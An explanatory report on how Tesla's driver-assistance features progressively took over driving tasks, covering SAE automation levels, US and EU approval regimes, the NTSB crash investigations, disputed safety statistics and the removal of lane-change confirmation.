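# How driver assistance took over more of the driving, and what commercial pressure had to do with it

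## What driver assistance does and what it leaves to the driver

Driver assistance technology does part of the driving while a human remains the driver. The simplest systems keep a set distance from the car ahead. The most capable ones on sale in 2026 steer, brake, change lanes and turn at junctions through a whole city trip, but the driver must still watch the road and is still legally responsible. Tesla, the American electric carmaker, has sold the best-known systems under two names. Autopilot, which reached customers in 2015, combines lane keeping with cruise control that reacts to traffic. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more expensive package that also works on city streets and, despite its name, requires the driver to keep watching the road.

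Between 2015 and 2026, Tesla handed one driving task after another to software, and other carmakers did the same to a lesser extent. It is hard to discuss how far commercial pressure explains this without knowing what the tasks are and whether the driver or the software handles each one at a given moment.

### The jobs

Someone or something has to steer, control speed and make decisions such as whether to overtake, which lane to take before a junction and when to pull out. When software makes those decisions, the driver may also have to approve them, for instance by flicking the turn signal to accept a lane change the car has proposed. Somebody also has to watch the road for anything that calls for a response, and somebody has to be ready to take over if the system fails or reaches its limits.

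Engineers divide the work in much the same way. Their usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), known as J3016, published by the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. The task doesn't include deciding where and when to travel. Taking over after a failure is a separate function, called the "fallback". SAE doesn't list approving a manoeuvre as a separate item, so a carmaker can stop asking the driver to confirm manoeuvres without changing the system's official description.

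### The SAE levels

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels by which driving tasks the system does. It replaced the 2018 edition of its standard in April 2021 but left the six levels unchanged, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021).

At Level 0 the human does everything. A car with automatic emergency braking is still Level 0, because the braking acts only for a moment. So is a car with old-fashioned cruise control, which holds a speed without reacting to anything outside the car. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both at once, while the human watches the road and corrects the system's mistakes. A Level 3 system does the entire driving task under stated conditions, while the human stays ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures,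 for example by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping, so the people in the car are passengers. A Level 5 system does the same without the stated conditions, on any road a human driver could manage.

The line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for what follows, because at Level 3 the system takes over the job of watching the road. A Level 2 driver has to supervise the system, while a Level 3 user only has to be receptive, in the way that a person can hear a fire alarm go off without having monitored it, to use SAE International's example. If a Level 3 system in a motorway traffic jam comes upon a crash scene that it cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over. The user should also notice a broken tie rod that pulls the car hard to the left, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a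 side mirror.

A Level 2 driver cannot count on a warning. According to SAE, there are events that a Level 2 system cannot recognise. The system cannot warn the driver about these, so the driver has to watch for them. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the standard, summarises the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

The carmaker determines a system's level of automation through the system's design and the instructions to the user, and the level does not rise just because the system gets better. SAE International states that nobody can work out the level by observing the car. The level depends on the role that the design gives the human, whether or not the human performs it. The current edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) keeps the example of a driver who fails to monitor the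 road with cruise control engaged. He still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

The levels also set minimum capabilities but no maximum. A system can pick its own lanes, stop for traffic lights, turn left across traffic and park, and still be Level 2 as long as its maker tells the human to keep watching. The Autopilot of 2015 and the FSD of 2026 are both Level 2, although they leave very different tasks to the human. Level 2 does not require anyone to be in the car. One of SAE's examples is a parking feature that the driver operates from outside by holding down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver lets go and the car stops.

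Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, objected that the automation levels reflect an engineer's view of the system rather than the driver's. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels and found that they don't cover everything these groups need, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. Koopman's complaint seems right for Tesla's expansion. The level establishes who must watch, but one has to go back to the list of jobs to see how the rest of the driving is divided.

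SAE also describes its levels as technical and not legal. Who pays after a crash is a matter for legislatures and courts.

### Limits that software can move

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. One system might be designed for motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, another for the streets of a military base in daylight at no more than 25 miles per hour. From Level 3 upward, the system must prevent engagement outside its domain, but at Level 2 SAE leaves the driver to judge when engagement is appropriate. A Level 2 system's limits can therefore appear only in the owner's manual, with nothing in the car to stop a driver from switching the system on outside them.

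Driver monitoring checks that the human is doing the job that remains, chiefly by sensing force on the steering wheel or by pointing a camera at the driver. SAE treats it as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance caused by complacency. It considers monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, because Level 1 has produced little misuse in practice and from Level 4 the system can bring the car to safety without help. The threshold is hard to set because drivers of ordinary cars often glance away, at a road sign or the radio, and SAE accepts that monitoring the road does not mean staring at it without a break. The carmaker has to decide how long a glance may last before the car warns the driver, and can change that limit later.

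Over-the-air updates make it easy for carmakers to revise such decisions. A carmaker can send new software to cars it has already sold, and overnight a car may gain a new function or stop requiring something of the driver. An update can also tighten a limit. According to UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe*, in November 2026 Tesla cut the margin by which its system in Europe may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Until then, a driver could have the car do 150 km/h on a road with a limit of 100. The same update renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving.

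### Release first or approve first

Before Tesla could send out that update, the Dutch vehicle authority had to approve it. No American authority would have had to.

Under US law, a carmaker certifies for itself that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards and then sells it. Owens described this system in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology* while he was deputy administrator of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The standards cover a fairly small part of the vehicle. Everything else must pose no unreasonable risk to safety, a requirement NHTSA enforces afterwards by investigating possible defects and requiring recalls. Owens added that the agency was in no position to write standards for technologies still under development. A carmaker could therefore release a new Level 2 feature without prior approval. As of late November 2026,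 still nobody in the United States approved driver-assistance software in advance, as TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* notes.

Owens concluded that regulation must follow technical maturity. NHTSA had once required air bags before it understood them well enough, and the bags killed or seriously injured people who sat too close to the steering wheel, many of them women. Meanwhile, carmakers with room to experiment had produced electronic stability control and the air bag itself. This history is a fair argument against writing detailed design rules too early, but a much weaker one against having somebody test a feature before the public gets it. His conclusion is also hard to apply to software that its maker keeps rewriting, because such software may never reach maturity in his sense.

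In the European Union, by contrast, an authority must verify that a vehicle complies before the maker may market it, as the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains. RDW, the Dutch authority, approved Tesla's FSD for the Netherlands in April 2026 on the basis that the driver remains responsible throughout. RDW added that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable, so its approval can't be used to judge the cars on American roads.

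The testing took more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports over 3,000 hours and 1,000 test runs by the authority itself, as well as data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW now requires monthly reports from Tesla, although the law requires only yearly ones. By June 2026, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven some 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define a relevant incident there, and the distance is short for judging the risk of death. At the 2019 American average, which Owens gives as 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths in ordinary traffic over the same distance would be about one-sixth.

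In Europe, a carmaker that needs prior approval can ask for an exception to the current rules, though it can later lose it. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) placed the Dutch approval under UN Regulation 171, the rules for driver control assistance, with more than 400 separate requirements. But the safety council ETSC objected in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the functions appeared to go beyond even the amendments to that regulation then in preparation. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* explains that the Dutch used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technology that does not comply with current rules. Other member states may recognise such an approval one by one. Extending it to the whole Union requires the support of 15 of the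 27 states, with at least 65% of the population. If they refuse, TechCentral.ie reports, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

### Autonomy creep

Autonomy creep happens when a system comes to do more by itself through steps that each seem too small to need a new safety decision.

Ordinary product improvement does not change how driving is divided between the driver and the software. If an update makes a car hold the middle of its lane more steadily through a bend, the software still steers and the driver still watches. An update that lets the car change lanes without waiting for the driver's signal does change the division, because it removes a point at which the driver had to look and agree. Such a change counts as creep when nobody reassesses whether a human can do all the remaining jobs well together. A declared move from Level 2 to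 Level 3 would not count, however large, because the carmaker would have to commit openly to a system that does the watching.

The distinction between improvement and creep blurs when better software makes drivers less attentive. A system that makes fewer mistakes gives its driver fewer occasions to act, so the driver can become complacent even though no one has decided that drivers may stop watching. SAE recommends monitoring the user because of this complacency. The change is still improvement by the definition above, but it becomes creep if the carmaker then relaxes the checks on the driver because so little seems to go wrong.

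The definition explains why the American arrangement is more exposed than the European one. In the United States, a step that stays within Level 2 needs no outside decision, whereas in Europe even the cut in the speed margin went through RDW first, although RDW considered it minor. The definition doesn't imply that any given step was dangerous or that anyone planned the sequence.

The table lists Tesla's main steps. Most dates are those of the first release in the United States, often to a limited group.

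| Date | Feature | Job taken from the human | Job left to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autopilot with Autosteer | Steering within the lane, together with speed | Choosing manoeuvres, watching, taking over |
| 2016 | Summon | Driving the car into or out of a parking space | Watching from outside, stopping the car |
| October 2018 | Navigate on Autopilot | Choosing lane changes and exits on the highway | Approving each lane change, watching, taking over |
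| April 2019 | Lane changes without confirmation (optional) | Approving each lane change | Watching, taking over |
| September 2019 | Smart Summon | Steering an empty car through a car park | Watching from a distance, stopping the car |
| October 2020 | FSD Beta for a few testers | Turns and junctions on city streets | Watching, taking over |
| November 2022 | FSD Beta for all North American buyers | None; Tesla drops the safety-score requirement | Watching, taking over |
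| March 2024 | FSD version 12 (end-to-end network) | None; a neural network replaces hand-written code | Watching, taking over |
| Mid-2024 | Attention check by cabin camera | Keeping force on the steering wheel | Eyes on the road, taking over |
| September 2024 | Actual Smart Summon | Staying as close to the car as Smart Summon required | Watching, stopping the car by phone |
| November 2024 | FSD version 13 | Leaving the parking space, reversing | Watching, taking over |
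| June 2025 | Robotaxi in Austin, employee in passenger seat | Sitting in the driver's seat | Watching, by the employee |
| October 2025 | FSD version 14 | Setting a maximum speed, parking on arrival | Choosing a speed profile, watching, taking over |
| January 2026 | Robotaxi in Austin, no employee in the car | Watching from inside the car | None for the passenger |

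## Lane keeping on the highway and where it could be switched on

Autosteer was the first Tesla feature that steered the car while it also controlled the speed, and most of its limits appeared only in the owner's manual. From October 2014, Tesla fitted the Model S with a forward radar, a forward-looking camera and 12 ultrasonic sensors with a reach of 16 feet, according to Automotive Fleet's *Tesla Software Enables More ‘Autopilot’ Features* (2015). Version 7.0, the software that used them for steering, reached customers over the air a year later, in mid-October 2015. In its launch statement, printed in CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here*, Tesla compared Autopilot to the systems that airline pilots use in clear conditions and added that the driver was still responsible for the car.

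### How Autosteer worked

The most detailed public description of highway lane keeping and where it could be switched on is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It can make recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them.

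Version 7.0 combined Tesla's adaptive cruise control, which handled speed, with Autosteer, which handled steering. The driver chose a cruising speed and a following distance, and the camera and radar checked for a vehicle ahead in the same lane. If the lane was clear, the car held the chosen speed. When it came up behind a slower vehicle, it braked at up to half the acceleration of gravity, kept the chosen distance and sped up again once the lane cleared. Autosteer used the camera to find the painted lane markings, predicted the car's path between them and turned the wheel to keep the car near the middle. Radar and ultrasonic sensors helped it detect other vehicles. Autosteer worked only when the cruise control was already on and the software could detect lane markings.

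Tesla had designed its driver assistance for traffic moving in the same direction as the car, not for vehicles crossing from the side. The automatic emergency braking recognised vehicles that were slow, stopped or slowing down ahead in the same lane. If the camera picked up an object that the software could not classify as a vehicle, the car braked only if the radar detected the object too. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 could handle crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, neither a Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to crossing vehicles.

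This gap matters a great deal on a road with junctions and driveways, but little on one that vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps, because nothing crosses there.

### The road limit in the manual and the one in the software

In its manual, Tesla told owners to use Autosteer "only on highways and limited-access roads" and to stay fully attentive. A limited-access road has ramps and no crossing traffic. The software did not enforce the road restriction, so a driver could switch Autosteer on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

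Early in 2016 Tesla released version 7.1, which cut back some functions to discourage risky driving. The NTSB later documented its speed caps. On a road without a centre divider, the car would go no more than 5 mph over the speed limit. Where the software could not detect a speed limit, it capped the cruising speed at 45 mph and displayed a message about a restricted road, though drivers could exceed this cap by pressing the accelerator. On roads that Tesla classed as "preferred", the driver could set any speed up to 90 mph.

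To apply these caps, the software identified the type of road from satellite positioning, commercial map data and speed signs read by the camera. Tesla had the information it needed to make Autosteer unavailable on unsuitable roads, but used it only to set a top speed. Its "preferred" category was also looser than the manual, since a road with a median could qualify even if it had junctions and private driveways.

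Later updates changed the conditions for using Autosteer but did not exclude any roads. In version 8, released in September 2016, Tesla shortened the time before a hands-off warning, made that time depend partly on the type of road, and locked out drivers who ignored repeated warnings. Autosteer still worked on any road with adequate markings. In early 2017, cars with Tesla's next generation of hardware received Autosteer for use at up to 45 mph on both divided highways and local roads.

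### The crash at Williston

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a 2015 Model S across northern Florida between two jobs. His route began on State Road 24, which has two lanes, no divider and a 60 mph limit. He kept the cruise control set to 70 mph for almost 29 minutes there, although the software allowed only 65. He then turned onto US-27A, which has four lanes and a grassy median for most of the way, but also junctions and driveways. He switched Autosteer on again before the median began. Tesla classed US-27A as a preferred road, so the car drove at the 74 mph he set, although the speed limit was 65.

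Just under two minutes later, near Williston, an oncoming truck turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him.

The NTSB found no sign in the car's data that the system had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car did not warn the driver or brake, and he did not brake or steer to avoid the truck. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and in that time the car registered his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

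The NTSB named the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

NHTSA had already closed its own investigation in January 2017, having found no defect and no case in which the systems had failed to work as Tesla designed them. The NTSB agreed with NHTSA on the facts but asked instead whether the design made sense for the people who would use it. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash showed what can happen when a company introduces automation "because we can". He argued that few owners read the manual, and that those who did could reasonably have taken US-27A for a highway.

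### Mobileye leaves

Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplied the vision technology for the first Autopilot cars, ended its partnership with Tesla in July 2016. Its chairman, Amnon Shashua, later said that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla gave a commercial explanation, saying that Mobileye had learned Tesla was developing its own camera vision, demanded that it stop, and withdrew support for future cars when Tesla refused.

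Both explanations may be true. Mobileye stood to lose Tesla as a customer to Tesla's own product, and it had a reputation to protect with the other carmakers it supplied, so its statement is weak evidence about Tesla's motives. Its technical point is well supported, though, because the NTSB's findings clearly show that drivers were using Autopilot in traffic it could not handle.

### Who decides where the system runs

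In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 systems (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo) build in safeguards that confine each system to the conditions it was designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that they had. According to the trade publication ISHN, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that safeguards to keep the driver from using the system on certain roads "were lacking".

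In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, Tesla argues that the driver is in control of the car at all times, whether or not they choose to engage Autosteer, and that they have agreed to supervise the system and can switch it off at any moment. If so, the driver also chooses which roads to use it on.

SAE's standard supports Tesla, since it leaves the driver of a Level 2 system to judge where to use it. A strict road limit would also take Autosteer away from attentive drivers on quiet divided roads where it might have helped them. The NTSB answered that a Level 2 system can handle less than a more automated one and so needs the restriction at least as much. It also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation over long periods. The NTSB has the better argument, mainly because a driver has no good way of knowing that the system can't detect crossing trucks. Tesla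 knew which situations it had designed for, and its software could distinguish between types of road.

If Tesla had restricted Autosteer to the roads it called "preferred," the driver could not have used it on State Road 24, but he could still have used it where he died. Only restricting it to roads with ramps and no crossing traffic would have prevented him from using it there.

A very similar crash followed in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a Model 3 that drove under a crossing trailer at 69 mph on a divided road with a 55 mph limit. Within five miles, 34 side roads and driveways joined that road. The driver had switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no force on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Even the European rule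 that the NTSB had cited after Williston, with a first warning after 15 seconds, would not have produced an alert in time. Autosteer would not have engaged if it had been limited to roads with only ramp access, though the driver could still have crashed without it.

### Did Autosteer reduce crashes?

Loose limits on where drivers could use Autosteer would be easier to defend if it had made driving safer overall. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017, it reported that Tesla's crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the finding on Twitter the same day.

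NHTSA did not publish the numbers behind its safety claim for Tesla's Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis firm in Maryland, requested them in February 2017 and had to sue. NHTSA argued that disclosure could harm Tesla's competitive position, and the firm did not get the data until November 2018. It published the results in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

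NHTSA measured crashes by airbag deployments. Across 43,781 cars, it counted 86 deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 deployments per million miles.

The trouble was in the mileage. To divide a car's miles into before and after, one needs the odometer reading at installation. For most cars, Tesla had supplied only an earlier reading, a later one, or neither. NHTSA left out the miles that it could not assign to either period but kept the crashes. The firm sorted nearly all the cars into four groups according to the readings available:

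| Odometer readings available | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles before | Deployments after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| One earlier and one later reading | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Later reading only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

The bottom two rows contain 18 crashes "before Autosteer" but no corresponding mileage. Removing only those 18 crashes from NHTSA's calculation shrinks the fall in the crash rate from 39% to 22%.

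The second row has a larger problem. NHTSA did not count about 59 million miles that these cars drove between the earlier and later readings. If the cars drove all those miles before Autosteer was installed, their rate rose from 0.44 to 0.71 deployments per million miles; if they drove them all afterwards, it fell from 1.59 to 0.37. The result could therefore range from a large benefit to a large harm depending on when the cars drove the missing miles, which nobody outside Tesla could tell. But the firm showed that the gap was concentrated among cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA's "before" rate was too high.

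Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete data. Their rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles.

These figures don't establish that Autosteer caused crashes. The complete group is 13% of the fleet, and nothing suggests that it is a random sample. The crash counts, 32 and 64, are so small that a simple calculation of chance variation gives a range of about 4% to 140% for the true increase. Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a statistical model and got the odd result that cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash. The firm acknowledged that even these data might not be accurate enough to measure the effect with confidence.

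Both figures also have faults that better odometer data would not fix. They compare all driving before installation with all driving after it, whether or not Autosteer was on. Tesla had enabled automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the "before" miles lacked those features, and any benefit from them could be mistaken for a benefit of Autosteer. NHTSA did not compare the cars with the same models without the Autopilot package, the obvious control group. Neither figure separates highways accessible only by ramps from other roads, so neither shows whether it was safe to use Autosteer on a road like US-27A.

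Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal (2019) that NHTSA was overworked and had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". When the reanalysis appeared, the agency told the British car magazine Autocar only that it was reviewing the report with interest.

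Insurance records are somewhat more informative. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, found in 2018 that Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, but no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. This is consistent with a modest benefit in minor crashes, but it doesn't establish one for serious crashes. Tesla claims that Autopilot is about ten times safer than the US average, but that comparison favours a system meant for highways, where crashes per mile are rarer than on other roads.

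### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a jury considered who decides where Autopilot may run, in a case about a crash on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee had Autopilot switched on in his 2019 Model S when his phone fell and he reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

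The crash happened on a two-lane country road, in conditions very different from those described in Tesla's manual. Unlike at Williston, the system had detected what was ahead. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, lists the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians among the things it detected. But in 2019 Autopilot had no function for stopping at stop signs.

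The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and had chosen not to prevent its use elsewhere. Tesla blamed only McGee, who had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The jury found McGee primarily responsible but also held Tesla liable and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

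Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. Business groups have sided with Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court not to create a duty for carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, which would presumably include a lock that restricts the system to certain types of road. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for business interests, argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

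## Lane changes: from driver confirmation to none

In the first Autopilot software, from October 2015, Autosteer kept the car in its lane and the driver decided when to change lanes. When the driver flicked the turn signal, the car steered itself into the next lane. The driver also had to check that the lane was free, because the car's ultrasonic sensors reached only 16 feet. A vehicle approaching from behind at 20 mph more than the car's speed covers that distance in about half a second.

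Tesla's software began selecting lane changes with Navigate on Autopilot, released in October 2018. The feature follows the planned route along a highway from on-ramp to off-ramp and plans lane changes to pass slower traffic or reach an exit. At first the car only suggested each lane change, and the driver had to confirm it with the turn-signal stalk. Electrek reported that Tesla had meant the car to make all the lane changes by itself, but had pulled the feature from the first release of its version 9 software for further validation.

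For several weeks, some owners in Tesla's early-access programme tried a version that changed lanes without driver confirmation. In mid-March 2019, Musk announced that Tesla had started rolling it out slowly to find and fix rare problems. On 3 April, days after the end of a quarter in which its deliveries had fallen by almost a third, Tesla began sending it to all American customers who had bought the necessary package.

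### The settings of April 2019

Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019) describes three new settings. "Enable at Start of Every Trip" activates Navigate on Autopilot by default whenever the driver uses Autopilot on a highway with a destination entered. If the driver sets "Require Lane Change Confirmation" to "no", the car changes lanes without waiting for the driver to confirm. "Lane Change Notification" lets the driver add a chime to the default visual warning and, in cars built after August 2017, a steering wheel vibration.

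The driver can stop a lane change by moving the turn signal or pressing a pop-up message on the touchscreen. The car changes lanes only when it detects the driver's hands on the wheel.

Together, the first two settings let a driver agree once, in a menu, to every lane change on later highway trips. If the driver chooses neither the chime nor the vibration, little besides a message on a screen shows that the car is about to change lanes.

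### From approval to veto

Tesla said the notifications gave drivers a chance to check their surroundings and decide whether to cancel. Drivers had the same chance before, but now the car no longer waited for them to confirm before changing lanes.

| How the lane change starts | Who picks the moment | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The driver flicks the turn signal (2015) | Driver | The car stays in its lane |
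| The car suggests it and the driver confirms (October 2018) | Software | The car stays in its lane |
| The car announces it and the driver may cancel (April 2019) | Software | The car changes lanes |

How much it matters whether the driver must confirm a lane change or can only cancel it depends on the driver. Suppose the software proposes an unsafe lane change *u* times per thousand miles. If the driver has to confirm, the car makes *u* × *c* unsafe changes, where *c* is the share of unsafe proposals the driver approves. If the driver can only cancel, the car makes *u* × (1 − *v*) unsafe changes, where *v* is the share the driver cancels in time.

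For a driver who checks the mirrors every time, *c* is close to zero and *v* is close to one, so the two designs are about equally safe. A driver reading a text message neither approves nor cancels anything, so *c* and *v* are both zero. That driver's car makes all of the unsafe changes with confirmation off and none with it on, when the driver instead misses an exit or spends a few miles behind a truck.

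The best argument for Tesla's change is that people who confirm dozens of lane changes a day may start flicking the stalk without looking. For them *c* is close to one, so the confirmation does little to protect anyone. Tesla's announcement doesn't show how common such drivers were or how many suggestions drivers had turned down. The number turned down would have been a useful clue to how often the software was wrong.

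Confirmation also gives drivers as long as they need to check the next lane, whereas a driver who can only cancel has to notice the prompt, look at the lane and react before the car moves. Requiring hands on the wheel helps a little because it rules out holding a phone with both hands, but it doesn't show where the driver is looking.

### What half a million miles can show

Tesla reported that drivers had covered more than 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot and that the cars had "successfully executed" more than 9 million suggested lane changes. That is about one every seven miles. But for nearly all of those miles, the driver had to approve each change first. The count leaves out suggestions that drivers rejected, which probably included the worst ones.

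There was much less evidence for removing the confirmation. Tesla's own testers and the early-access owners had driven "more than half a million miles" without it. At the same frequency, that would mean roughly 70,000 lane changes. Tesla had reviewed the occasions when drivers took over, and concluded that "when used properly" both versions offered "comparable levels of safety".

This method would miss inattentive drivers, for whom the change mattered most. A driver has to be watching to take over, so if an inattentive driver failed to stop a lane change and other people had to brake to avoid the car, the incident would not appear among the takeovers. The conclusion also excludes these drivers because it applies only "when used properly". Employees and owners who volunteer to test new software may also be more alert than ordinary customers.

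Crashes would be a better measure, but Tesla did not say whether any occurred in the half a million miles. If there were none, the statistical rule of three applies. After *n* miles without a crash, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of seeing no crashes in *n* miles at a constant rate *r* is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.

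For half a million miles, the limit is 6 crashes per million miles. Tesla reported one accident per 2.87 million miles on Autopilot in the first quarter of 2019, or about 0.35 per million. Half a million miles without a crash would therefore be compatible with a crash rate 17 times Autopilot's usual rate. Even if removing the confirmation had tripled the rate, the testers would have had about a 60% chance of avoiding a crash.

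The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that crashes are independent of one another. Neither assumption is quite true, and careful testers on familiar roads would make the real evidence even weaker. The calculation also leaves out what Tesla could learn from near misses, which are much more common than crashes and can reveal a serious fault in far fewer miles.

In the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same mathematics to calculate that fully autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving to establish safety.

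Requiring 275 million miles before Tesla released an optional setting would be unfair, but about 8.6 million crash-free miles would have been enough to show that the crash rate was no higher than Autopilot's usual one. Customers had driven 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot in just over five months. Tesla could have offered the setting to a larger group, kept a similar group on the old version and compared the two before releasing it more widely.

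### Consumer Reports' road test

In May 2019 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests products, reported on testing the new setting in its own Model 3 on Connecticut highways. Its testers found the car far less competent at changing lanes than a human driver. It cut in front of other vehicles without leaving enough room, overtook in ways that broke state law, and had trouble with vehicles approaching fast from behind. The testers often had to step in. Jake Fisher, who ran the car testing, complained that the driver ended up helping the system when it should have been the other way round.

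Consumer Reports tested one car on a small number of roads, so its results can't establish a crash rate or confirm or refute Tesla's claim of comparable safety. They do identify specific faults, and of these, the car's trouble with fast traffic approaching from behind leaves the driver the least time to cancel a lane change.

Tesla had said in its April announcement that the feature did not make the car autonomous and that drivers were responsible for keeping control at all times. That settles who is to blame for a bad lane change, but it does not answer Fisher's complaint about how much work the system made for the person supervising it.

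### Why European drivers kept the confirmation

Tesla first released the new setting only in the United States and promised it to other markets subject to validation and regulatory approval. UN Regulation 79, the steering rules that the EU applies, classified automated lane changes by the driver's role. In Category C, the driver commands each lane change. In Category D, the system proposes a lane change and makes it only after the driver confirms. In Category E, the system keeps changing lanes for long periods without further confirmation. The regulation set technical requirements for Category C but not for D or E, so carmakers had no ordinary way to get unconfirmed lane changes approved in Europe. European owners could use Navigate on Autopilot, but they had to start each lane change with the stalk.

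The rules have since loosened, first for motorways. UN Regulation 171 now allows a car on a motorway to change lanes by itself, and to be driven hands-free if it monitors the driver closely. BMW already had approval for hands-free motorway driving combined with automated lane changes, as RDW pointed out in April 2026, and Ford had approval for hands-free motorway driving under the Article 39 exemption. On other roads, the existing rules still required hands on the wheel, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom.

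The Dutch approval of FSD on 10 April 2026 was a larger step because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel in cities and on rural roads while the car began manoeuvres by itself. Six days later, ETSC wrote to RDW that it had long had serious concerns about both hands-off use and system-initiated manoeuvres.

The Dutch version has a safeguard that Tesla's American customers lacked in 2019. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. The car warns an inattentive driver and, if the inattention continues, temporarily blocks the system. According to TechCentral.ie, a driver who looks away during a manoeuvre also gets a strike. This monitoring addresses inattention more directly than requiring a hand on the wheel, but a camera can detect only where drivers are looking, not whether they have judged the gap in the next lane.

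### The evidence behind the Dutch approval

In April RDW stated that the system's strict monitoring of the driver made it "safer than other driver assistance systems". In its June explanation RDW called the system "at least as safe as" the others. RDW did not explain the change in wording, but the later claim is weaker and easier to support.

RDW had compared data from recent Teslas without FSD with data from test cars that had used it in Europe. Electrek (2026) reported that the programme also included more than 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 test-track scenarios. RDW cited 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) of European driving. By the rule of three, even no crashes over that distance would show only that the crash rate was below about 2.7 per million miles, so the approval had to rest largely on other evidence.

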